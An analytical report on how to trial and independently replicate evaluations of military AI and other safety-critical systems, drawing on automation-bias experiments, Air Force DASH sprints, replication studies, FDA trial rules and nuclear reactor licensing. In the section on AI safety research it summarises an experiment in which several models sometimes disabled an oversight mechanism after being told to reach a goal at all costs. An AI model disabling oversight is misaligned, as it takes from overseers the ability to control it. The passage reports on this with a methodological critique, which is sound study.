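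The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes, including the poor performance of the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft. It also criticised how Patriot divided work between software and crew. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army trained operators to trust it, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

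Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that this information did not reach operator training. Designers and testers had also paid "little explicit attention" to which tasks the automation left to the crew and whether people could reasonably perform them. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but this was another design argument, since more control helps only if operators use it well. In 2013, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged that Patriot training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

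The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the airliner's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement within seconds and counter it with techniques they already knew. On two flights, a faulty reading triggered the software repeatedly, and the crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

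Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that those tests reproduced the nose-down movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, the bad sensor data also triggered a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had several apparent problems to diagnose at once. The day before the Indonesian aircraft crashed, a different crew had met the same fault on it and landed safely. A crew could therefore respond as Boeing expected, but the simulator tests were a poor guide to how often ordinary crews would.

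### Designing the trial

To test the video program, a team could randomly assign trained analysts from ordinary units to work with or without it. Both groups would watch the same video at the pace expected in operations, with the usual radio calls and other alerts. Unaided analysts also make mistakes, so the testers would compare the two groups to see what the program changes. For the group using the program, they would plant wrong marks at about the rate the program produces them.

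The plan should list four outcomes: the time analysts take, the number of civilian vehicles each group reports as military, the miss rate, and the share of correct marks that analysts reject. Rejecting correct information can be as deadly as accepting an error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

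Errors planted in a trial should be about as rare as real ones, because people may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If half the marks in a trial were wrong, analysts might be far more alert than they would be at work.

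A realistic error rate makes the trial long, however. The plan that allows 8 misses needs 286 planted errors. At 30 marks an hour, an analyst needs nearly 17 hours to review 500 marks, and if 1% of the marks are wrong, only five of those 500 are errors. If answers from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs about 400 errors, and therefore 80 analysts and more than 1,300 hours of work. If only one mark in 1,000 is wrong, reviewing enough marks to include even the original 286 errors would take over 9,500 hours.

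The comparison with unaided analysts can need a large sample too. Suppose unaided analysts report 2% of civilian vehicles as military, and using the program halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 2,300 civilian vehicles in each group. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, it needs about 23,500, before any correction for similar answers from the same analyst.

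A team that can't do this could run shorter trials in which one mark in 5, 20 or 50 is wrong, and see whether analysts miss a larger share of the errors as they become rarer. If they do, results from trials with frequent errors can't support a claim about normal use. The team could also plant errors in routine training over several months, much as airport-security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the team does this during live operations, the software must remove each planted mark before a commander can act on it.

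### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) used a military task but tested civilians. In the preregistered experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each participant made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

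They did so 23% of the time. In the rounds with AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But their main measure counted every switch, including switches to correct advice, which a good operator should make. About half the advice was wrong, far more than most users would tolerate in a fielded system. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own answers.

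In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the other group. These estimates adjust for practice scores, background in AI and some other differences.

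This suggests that military training helps, but the experiment can't separate training from selection. West Point chooses its students, only 45% of the invited cadets took part, and the public had answered three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice, compared with 52% for the public.

Judging by the number of trials, the 8.3% is the share of all wrong advice that led a cadet to abandon a correct answer. It is not the miss rate either, because it leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer. Those errors would also go undetected. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, counting these cases would add about 23 percentage points, bringing the miss rate to roughly 31%.

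Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it would often be sensible. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Telling analysts that a program is validated might therefore raise their miss rate, so testers should give them the same description that users will get in the field.

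Two of the three researchers on the cadet study also ran the original study, so the cadet study is not an independent replication. The cadets were also not experienced operators. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers, who may be more or less prone to the bias.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested serving personnel in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At these two-week events in Las Vegas, software teams build AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in simulated combat. Americans and Canadians took part in the first event, and British operators had joined by the third.

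Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that battle managers at the first event worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because everyone used the new software second, practice may explain some of the improvement. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes a comparison of crews with and without the tools at the second event, and Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives results for the third.

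| Event | Task | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible against a target | Decisions seven times faster; machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| Summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; accuracy similar to people's, but only 70% of recommendations valid in one case |
| September 2025 | Plan courses of action | Up to 90% faster; 97% of the best software's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

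These are large gains in speed, and the September result suggests that good software can plan better than people under time pressure. However, that result compares the best software with human performance in general. The public accounts don't give the number of operators or their miss rate. The accuracy figures mostly compare the software's answers with people's, so they can't show how many bad recommendations a crew would have accepted.

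Some of the software's recommendations at the second event were bad. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that it could, for example, propose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He concluded that a human would still have to check the options. At the same event, two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking all of one tool's output in the same hour would have left less than 0.6 seconds for each solution. Operators would probably see a short ranked list instead, so errors near the top would matter most.

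In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks in a larger event. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes operators looking for flaws in the software while its developers sat behind them and made changes, so this was developmental testing rather than a trial of a fixed version. An Air Force colonel told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the organisers of a later sprint again compared runs with and without the suppliers' tools, but it gives no numerical results. Much the same group of Air Force organisations has run the whole series, and the tasks and software have changed from one event to the next, so the events don't replicate one another.

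Air Force researchers recorded operators' performance and workload at the second event, so they may already have the data to calculate a miss rate. If not, the organisers could freeze the software for the last few days of a future sprint and plant unworkable options, such as an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud, among its top recommendations.

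## What independent replication adds

Suppose the analysts pass the trial of the video program, missing no more than 8 of 286 planted errors. If the team followed its plan, inadequate analysts had less than a 5% chance of passing by luck. But this figure holds only if the trial was sound. The evaluators might have mislabelled some of the video, planted errors too easy to spot, or accidentally given the analysts hints. More tests run the same way would repeat these mistakes, but another team using different methods might expose them.

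### Forms of replication

*Reproduction* means obtaining the same result from the original data and analysis. *Replication* means testing the same claim with new data, and it is independent if a different team does it. The table ranks four ways to check the analysts' result, starting with the one that can expose the least.

| Check | In the example | What it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
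| Rerun the analysis | An outsider runs the team's code on the original answers | Arithmetic slips and miscounted answers | Whether the trial measured the right thing |
| New test data | The same team plants new errors in new video | A result that depended on luck or on one batch of video | The team's habits, such as planting only one kind of error |
| New team and method | Another laboratory films its own video, writes its own answer key and devises its own errors | Wrong labels, easy errors and unintended hints | Whether other units would do as well |
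| New site with new users | A unit that took no part in the first trial uses the program on its own training area | Dependence on one unit's skill, equipment or terrain | Places and enemy tactics that nobody has tried |

Even the weakest check can find a mistake. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. The analysts' trial allows at most 8 misses for a pass, so a single miscounted answer could reverse the decision.

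A replication also has to test the same claim, and people can disagree about whether it does. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on which feature matters to the claim. For a military system, the operating envelope settles much of this beforehand. If the claim covers open desert by day with trained analysts, a second unit's failure to reproduce the result under those conditions counts against it, even in a different desert, but a failure at night doesn't refute it.

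### How often published findings survive

Psychologists were among the first to replicate findings on a large scale. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 published studies. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications' effects were on average half as large.

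DARPA later funded SCORE, a much larger effort that drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as economics, education and psychology. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives results for three kinds of check.

| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 143 | 54% reproduced precisely, 74% at least approximately |
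| Same data, other reasonable analyses | 100 | 74% of the new analyses reached the original conclusion |
| New data | 164 | 49% replicated |

Reproduction depended heavily on what the original authors had kept and shared. When they supplied both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely, compared with 11% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A military team can avoid most of this difficulty in reproducing results by archiving the raw answers and the analysis code on the day the trial ends, even if both stay classified.

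The failures with new data are harder to interpret. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small samples can't explain most of the failures unless the true effects were much smaller than the published ones. Tyner and colleagues add that a replication can be badly designed, or differ from the original in a way nobody thought important. They also chose only positive findings to repeat, which makes some decline inevitable. The same thing happens when a programme repeats only the trials its system passed. Analysts whose true miss rate is 5% can pass the trial only by recording 2.8% or less, so their next result will probably be worse.

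Whether a replication succeeds also depends on how success is defined. Across thirteen ways of judging whether a finding had replicated, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The plan for a replication therefore needs its own decision rule and an adequate sample. Most good analysts would fail a trial with only 59 planted errors, so a failure would be weak evidence against the claim. Even with 286 errors, analysts with a true miss rate of 2% would fail at least one of two trials 23% of the time. The plan could call for a third trial after a split result. If the trials don't share a flaw, analysts with a 2% miss rate would pass at least two of three 96% of the time, and those with a 5% miss rate would do so less than 1% of the time.

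SCORE's rates don't predict how often trials of military AI would replicate. Most of its papers predate recent reforms in their fields, and none tested a fixed version of a machine against a threshold. Two of its other findings apply more readily. Results from the different kinds of check were only weakly related, so a result that holds when the analysis is rerun may still fail with new data. People also predicted which findings would replicate with 76–78% accuracy, while three automated methods did not do so consistently. A programme that can't repeat every trial could ask outside experts which results they doubt most and repeat those first.

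### Two passes that share a flaw

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a true claim passes a study 80% of the time and a false one passes 5% of the time, one pass has a ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16, and two independent passes have a ratio of 16², or 256.

Now add a 10% chance that the study has a flaw that lets any claim pass, such as planted errors so obvious that even careless analysts would catch them. The ratio for one pass falls to:

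(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 5.7

If a second study would have the same flaw whenever the first did, the ratio for two passes is:

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8²) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05²) ≈ 6.6

If each study has a 10% chance of a flaw, independent of the other, the ratio for two passes is the square of the ratio for one pass, or about 32. The last column shows what these ratios imply for someone who started with even odds that the claim was true.

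| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, possible flaw | 5.7 | 85% |
| Two passes, shared flaw | 6.6 | 87% |
| Two passes, independent flaws | 32 | 97% |
| Two passes, no flaw possible | 256 | 99.6% |

A second study adds very little when it shares the first one's flaw. A third study with the same flaw weakens the evidence, because the likelihood ratio for three passes drops to 5.6. True claims fail one sound study in five, so an unbroken run of passes makes it more likely that the studies would pass any claim. Partial independence helps, but if about half of the risk of a flaw is common to both studies, the ratio for two passes is still only 11.

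The 10% is an invented figure, but there is good evidence that separate teams make related mistakes. The 27 programs that undermined the case for majority voting came from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification, for software that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million further inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent. Some of these shared failures involved programs from both universities. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying one another. Two test teams that never met could likewise mislabel the same pickups.

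Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007) studied a related question, whether a safety argument becomes stronger when it has two "legs", one based on testing and the other on mathematical verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the remaining doubt to a third. In other examples, adding a second leg lowered their confidence even though it fully supported the claim, much as the third pass does above. They used an idealised model and took no position on how often this happens in real assessments.

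A second team should list what its trial would share with the first, such as the source of the video, the answer key, the software that plants the errors and the office that pays for the work. It can then change the items most likely to hide a flaw. Changing the answer key probably matters more than moving the trial to another building.

### The two-trial standard for medicines

US drug regulation relied on replication for decades. In 1962, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the authority to require substantial evidence that a drug works, which the agency took to mean two adequate and well-controlled clinical trials, according to STAT. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that Congress changed the law in 1997 to allow approval based on one such trial and confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or evidence from related drugs. In cancer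 medicine, most approvals came to rely on a single trial.

In February 2026, the FDA made one trial plus confirmatory evidence its default for drug approval. Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as senior FDA officials in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept the statistical case for two trials, which cut the chance that a useless drug succeeds from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that a second trial made the most sense when scientists knew little about how drugs worked. Researchers can now often trace a drug's effect from its molecular target to the patient, and a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

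The figure of 6 in 10,000 assumes that the two trials share no flaw. If there were a 1% chance that both compared the drug with the same outdated treatment and so made a useless drug look good, the figure would be about 106 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary similarly warn that poor comparisons, dubious outcomes or an analysis devised afterwards can mislead regulators however many trials there are. They hope that reviewers with only one trial will examine it more closely.

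The FDA may still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear, if the outcome is short-term or only a stand-in for the one that matters, or if the first trial had a weakness. These exceptions apply to much of military AI. Nobody can predict from the video program's design how alert its users will be, and a score in an exercise is only a stand-in for performance in war. The gate that blocks unconfirmed marks is a better candidate for a single trial, because engineers can read its code and explain why it should work. Cost is also less of an obstacle than for drugs. A second trial of the analysts might take another 1,300 hours of their time, which would burden a unit but cost very little compared with a targeting system.

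### Replication in AI safety research

Independent checks appear to be rare in AI safety. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim. Only one person did the coding, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 27.8%. The measure also counts against new papers, which can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, although they could cite an outside audit.

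Repeating an experiment doesn't help much if every version leaves the same alternative explanation open. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI models "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Several projects reported success, with the chimpanzee Washoe learning 132 signs and the gorilla Koko more than 1,000. But the researchers were close to their animals, interpreted the signs themselves and seldom checked whether chance could explain the results. The psychologist Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found from the videos that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. The earlier projects shared weaknesses that only a change of method revealed, although their results had seemed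 to confirm one another.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then gave it an opportunity to disable an oversight mechanism. Several models sometimes disabled it. Repeating the experiment with ten more models would show that the behaviour is common, but not whether the models were scheming or just following an emphatic instruction. A control condition with a milder instruction would help distinguish these explanations. Summerfield and colleagues want stronger methods because they take the risk seriously.

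AI could make some kinds of checking much cheaper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. Each task gives an AI agent a paper with one results figure removed and an hour to recreate the figure by running the experiment, often on a smaller scale. Their agent, Faraday, outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from papers outside its training field. An AI judge scored each attempt from 0 to 1 rather than as a pass or fail, so these percentages compare the agents and don't measure the share of findings that replicated.

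An agent used as a sceptic could also lose marks for correctly finding a result to be false, because two of the five scoring criteria reward a close match with the original figure and support for the paper's claim. GPT-5.5 was both Faraday's coding tool and the judge, so a mistake typical of that model might enter an experiment and go unnoticed in the grading. Human experts did agree that Faraday's work was better where the judge rated it higher. For the video program, an agent on a classified network could rerun the analysis in minutes and try other reasonable analyses, but it could not supply new footage or new analysts.

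### Replicating under secrecy

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to check, because developers withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions. They propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sort such claims into three tiers. If authors publish enough for others to rerun the test, they can make the claim at full strength. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel can examine the material, and the claim gets strong but qualified support. If nobody outside can see the material, authors may mention the claim as background but not as evidence that a model is safe to release.

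The third tier is the most useful for military programmes. Classification may be a good reason to withhold evidence, but it doesn't make the remaining evidence stronger. A programme office that can't show its trial to anyone should claim less than one whose results a cleared outsider has checked.

A custodian can use sealed test data to replicate a claim about the program's own error rate, by running the frozen version on video the developers have never seen and releasing only the number of errors. The custodian must limit how often developers may try, because every extra attempt raises the chance of a false pass. New footage also gives less protection than it seems to if the people who labelled the old footage also label the new.

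Replicating a claim about analysts requires a second team with security clearances, perhaps from another service. The team would receive the frozen program and the written claim, but not the first team's answer key or detailed results, and it would report to someone outside the programme. This arrangement has precedents in the nuclear field, where weapons laboratories review each other's work and regulators have run their own reactor tests. The Pentagon's operational test office would be an obvious choice to oversee the replication, although cuts in 2025 left it with far fewer staff.

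Allies could add more independence because they have their own terrain, training and video archives. An ally could deposit its plan, run the trial on its own range and send back only the counts, without either country handing over raw footage. Canadian and British operators joined the US Air Force's DASH experiments, but Americans ran those events, so the experiments gained new users but not an independent team. Allied trials can still share a flaw if both countries buy the program from the same supplier and accept that supplier's answer key.

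METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how much an outside review can establish when the evidence has to stay secret. For about 11 weeks, METR staff examined internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. With this access, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to the news article *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The article also says that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it access to their models.

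Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges in its summary (available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

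METR was at least free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR could state that it had held back nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Military evaluators could make the same kind of statement, so that readers know how much of a verdict they are taking on trust.

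The November assessment was still one team's reading of one company's data. A second cleared team could have examined the same evidence without knowing METR's conclusions. In SCORE, about a quarter of the new analyses of the same data reached a different conclusion from the original. METR's own staff also disagreed about parts of the November assessment.

### Repeated reviews and new evidence

Replication takes time, and the Pentagon is trying to remove repeated steps. On 28 September 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of counter-drone systems. According to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a system that has passed a weapons safety review will not need another while its configuration and use case stay the same, unless a "material change" brings a new risk. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must also use test results and approvals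 from other parts of the government to speed up their own decisions, and weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

Sharing test paperwork between offices makes sense and is compatible with the case for replication. A second office that reviews the first office's test report may catch a slip in the reasoning, but its conclusions still depend on the same trial, including any flaws. If the review takes three months, a base might go without a defence against drones for that time while the review adds almost no new evidence.

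Officials may mistake a new trial for another repeated review. A flaw present from the start is not a material change, so it gives nobody a reason to look again. Suppose a jammer's original trial, held in open desert, missed its effect on aircraft radios. Ten bases relying on that trial would all have the same problem, which a short test at a base beside an airport might have revealed. The department's announcement does not say whether a new location counts as a new use case. The task force that coordinates counter-drone work adopted standard test guidelines in March 2026, which should make results easier to compare, but every test that follows them will have the same omissions.

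Officials could accept the existing documents and ask only whether the new site or its users differ in a way that could change the result. If not, they can approve the system at once. If so, they can already grant an interim or time-limited approval under the memo when earlier tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and the base can collect new evidence in the meantime. By the zero-failure rule, 29 runs without harmful interference would show with 95% confidence that the jammer causes it on at most 10% of uses at that site, and 299 such runs would lower the limit to 1%.

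## How nuclear engineering accepts designs it cannot fully test

Nobody can break the main coolant pipe of a working nuclear power station to see whether the emergency cooling works, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Engineers in both fields do without the kind of repeated full test that a base can run by switching on a jammer 299 times to see whether it disturbs aircraft radios. They still have to decide which designs are safe, so they combine calculation with partial tests, and they have had decades to work out when that combination is good enough.

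### The US rule for novel reactors

A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling even in an accident. Older plants use pumps, which need power. *Passive* designs rely on gravity and the natural circulation of hot and cold water. The claim that these designs are safe because gravity never fails is a design argument. Gravity's reliability doesn't establish that enough water will reach the core in time.

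The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule for such designs, 10 CFR 50.43(e). It covers reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs that US regulators licensed before 1997, or that use simplified, passive or other innovative safety features. The government's online text, eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, gives applicants two routes to approval. One has three conditions, and the applicant must meet them all:

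- Analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these has demonstrated how each safety feature performs.
- The same kinds of evidence show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable.
- Enough data exist to assess the computer codes behind the safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.

The other route is to test a prototype plant over the same range. The NRC may then impose extra requirements on the plant's site, safety features or operation to protect staff and the public during the tests.

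An applicant could meet the condition on individual features by calculation alone, but the condition on data requires measurements to check the code used in the calculation.

The rule doesn't define "enough" data, so the NRC's staff have to judge that for each design. Other rules set numerical thresholds. After a pipe break in a typical water-cooled reactor, the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and the company must allow for uncertainty in the calculation. If it finds an error in its code that changes this temperature by more than 50°F, it has 30 days to report the error and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of amendments proposed in July 2026, keeps these figures.

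### Testing the AP600

Westinghouse's AP600, a 600-megawatt passive design from the 1990s, went through this process under an earlier version of the rule. If a pipe breaks, valves open in stages and release steam until the pressure in the reactor has fallen almost to that of the surrounding building. Water from a tank above the core can then run in. The pressure has to fall this far because a 10-metre column of water adds only about one atmosphere, while an operating reactor is at about 155. With so little force behind the water, a pocket of steam that a pump would push aside might impede the flow.

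Engineers decide what to test by drawing up a *phenomena identification and ranking table*. A panel of experts divides each accident into phases and lists the physical processes in each. It then ranks each process by its effect on a chosen outcome, such as whether water still covers the core, and records how well the process is understood. In a small pipe break, for example, the flow through the last set of valves matters a great deal late in the accident but not at the start, when those valves are shut. Engineers first test the processes that matter a lot and are poorly understood.

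Westinghouse tested valves, tanks and a heat exchanger separately. These *separate-effects tests* show whether a computer code simulates one process correctly. Westinghouse then ran *integral tests* on scaled models of the whole cooling system, which can show how the parts affect one another. An NRC document compares the three facilities used for the integral tests.

| Facility | Volume compared with the AP600 | Height and pressure | Who used it for the AP600 |
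|---|---|---|---|
| SPES-2, Italy | 1/395 | Full height, full pressure | Westinghouse |
| Oregon State University | 1/200 | Reduced height, low pressure | Westinghouse and the NRC |
| ROSA, Japan | 1/30 | Full height, full pressure | The NRC, with a Japanese institute |

Such small models can be informative because they can reproduce the timing of events in the real system. Suppose engineers keep the height and pressure the same and divide the volume, flow and heat by 30. The model's tank then holds a thirtieth of the water and drains at a thirtieth of the rate, so it empties in the same time as the real one.

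Not everything shrinks in proportion, though. A pipe with 1/30 of the cross-section has about 5.5 times as much wall area per litre of water, and one with 1/395 has about 20 times as much. The walls therefore store and lose too much heat. *Investigation of the applicability and limitations of the ROSA Large-Scale Test Facility*, a report for the NRC, found that ROSA's distortions become important in slow accidents and in those where the two sides of the AP600 behave differently.

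For this reason, the NRC used ROSA to obtain large-scale data for validating codes, without trying to simulate the AP600 fully, as an NRC official explained at a planning meeting. Engineers enter the rig's dimensions into the code, including its distortions, and compare the predicted pressures, temperatures and water levels with the measurements. If the code works at several scales, they have a reason to trust it at full size, where nobody can run the test.

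### The regulator's own tests

Westinghouse had to supply the evidence for its design. The NRC did not need its own tests to certify the AP600, but it wanted an independent basis for its decision. According to *ROSA/AP600 testing*, the NRC reached an agreement with the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, which ran the ROSA test rig, and paid to modify the rig to resemble the AP600. Advisers to the NRC agreed that it needed independent research to make sure its own codes could assess the whole plant. They thought it could leave low-pressure tests to Westinghouse, but the NRC later ran some of those too.

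The NRC also asked its independent safety committee to review the list of tests, the changes to the rig and the instruments, according to the *ACRS Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (1993). The review came about a year before researchers presented the first results, when the committee could still influence what they measured.

In the first phase, the NRC ran a variety of accidents, some more severe than the plant's design had to withstand. *NRC confirmatory AP600 safety system phase I testing* reports that the safety systems appeared to work as designed, that the core was in no danger of heating up, and that the systems did not interfere with one another. But it also identified three phenomena for further study:

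- Steam might condense so quickly after the valves opened that water slammed into the pipes.
- Cold water returning from a heat exchanger formed a layer along the bottom of a pipe, with much hotter water above it.
- Flow and pressure oscillated throughout the system after the last valves opened.

The tests therefore supported the main safety claim but also produced effects that engineers had to explain. The computer codes of the time mostly assigned a single temperature to the water at each point along a pipe, so they couldn't represent the cold layer. The NRC still had to find out whether the three effects would occur in a real AP600 and, if so, whether they would matter.

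The agency certified the AP600 design at the end of 1999 without a prototype. Nobody built an AP600, but Westinghouse developed it into the larger AP1000 and argued that most of the old tests covered the new plant's conditions. Steam in the larger reactor might carry more water out through the last valves, so researchers ran further tests of that process at Oregon State. AP1000s now operate in China and the United States, but none has had a major pipe break, so the claim about accidents still depends on scaled tests and validated codes.

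### Whether the reforms changed the standard

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to create a faster approval route for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon had already tested, with reviews focused solely on new risks. The NRC and the Department of Energy signed an agreement along similar lines that October. Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that some scientists and former regulators warned the plans could endanger public health.

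In April 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed adding a third option to the two in 50.43(e), under which an applicant could cite an earlier authorisation and successful tests by the Department of Energy (DOE) or the Department of Defense (DOD). The final rule, released in October, puts the option in a separate paragraph, 50.43(f). According to the NRC, applicants may use the earlier authorisation as evidence, but they must identify how it satisfies the regulations, including 50.43(e), and address any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency revised its text after some commenters feared lower safety standards.

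The written standard is therefore still in place, and the July 2026 package doesn't amend 50.43 either. Part 53 contains a closely related requirement. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative licensing route that the NRC affirmed in March 2026.

However, the checks behind the standard may be weakening. The July package would let companies change some analysis methods without NRC review if they adopt an acceptable validation programme. It would also let some plants treat the largest pipe breaks as accidents that the design does not have to handle in full. The agency hopes to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

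The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes another rule, which would end the independent committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The Commission could still request specific reviews, as it did for ROSA. But the NRC has also been losing staff, and one commissioner told Congress in May that those who left were the most senior and experienced.

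The NRC says it will still review every application independently. But if its staff look only at what has changed since the Department of Energy's tests, the NRC could issue a commercial licence based on a mistake in those tests.

### Safety limits for nuclear weapons

The United States sets numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1968, Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set the limits for component failures, which became known as the Walske criteria. *One-point safety* covers the case where the conventional explosive inside a weapon goes off at a single point, such as when a bullet hits it.

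| Situation | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion, over the weapon's lifetime, of an accidental nuclear detonation |
| Accident, such as a fire or crash | 1 in a million, per accident, of an accidental nuclear detonation |
| Explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT |

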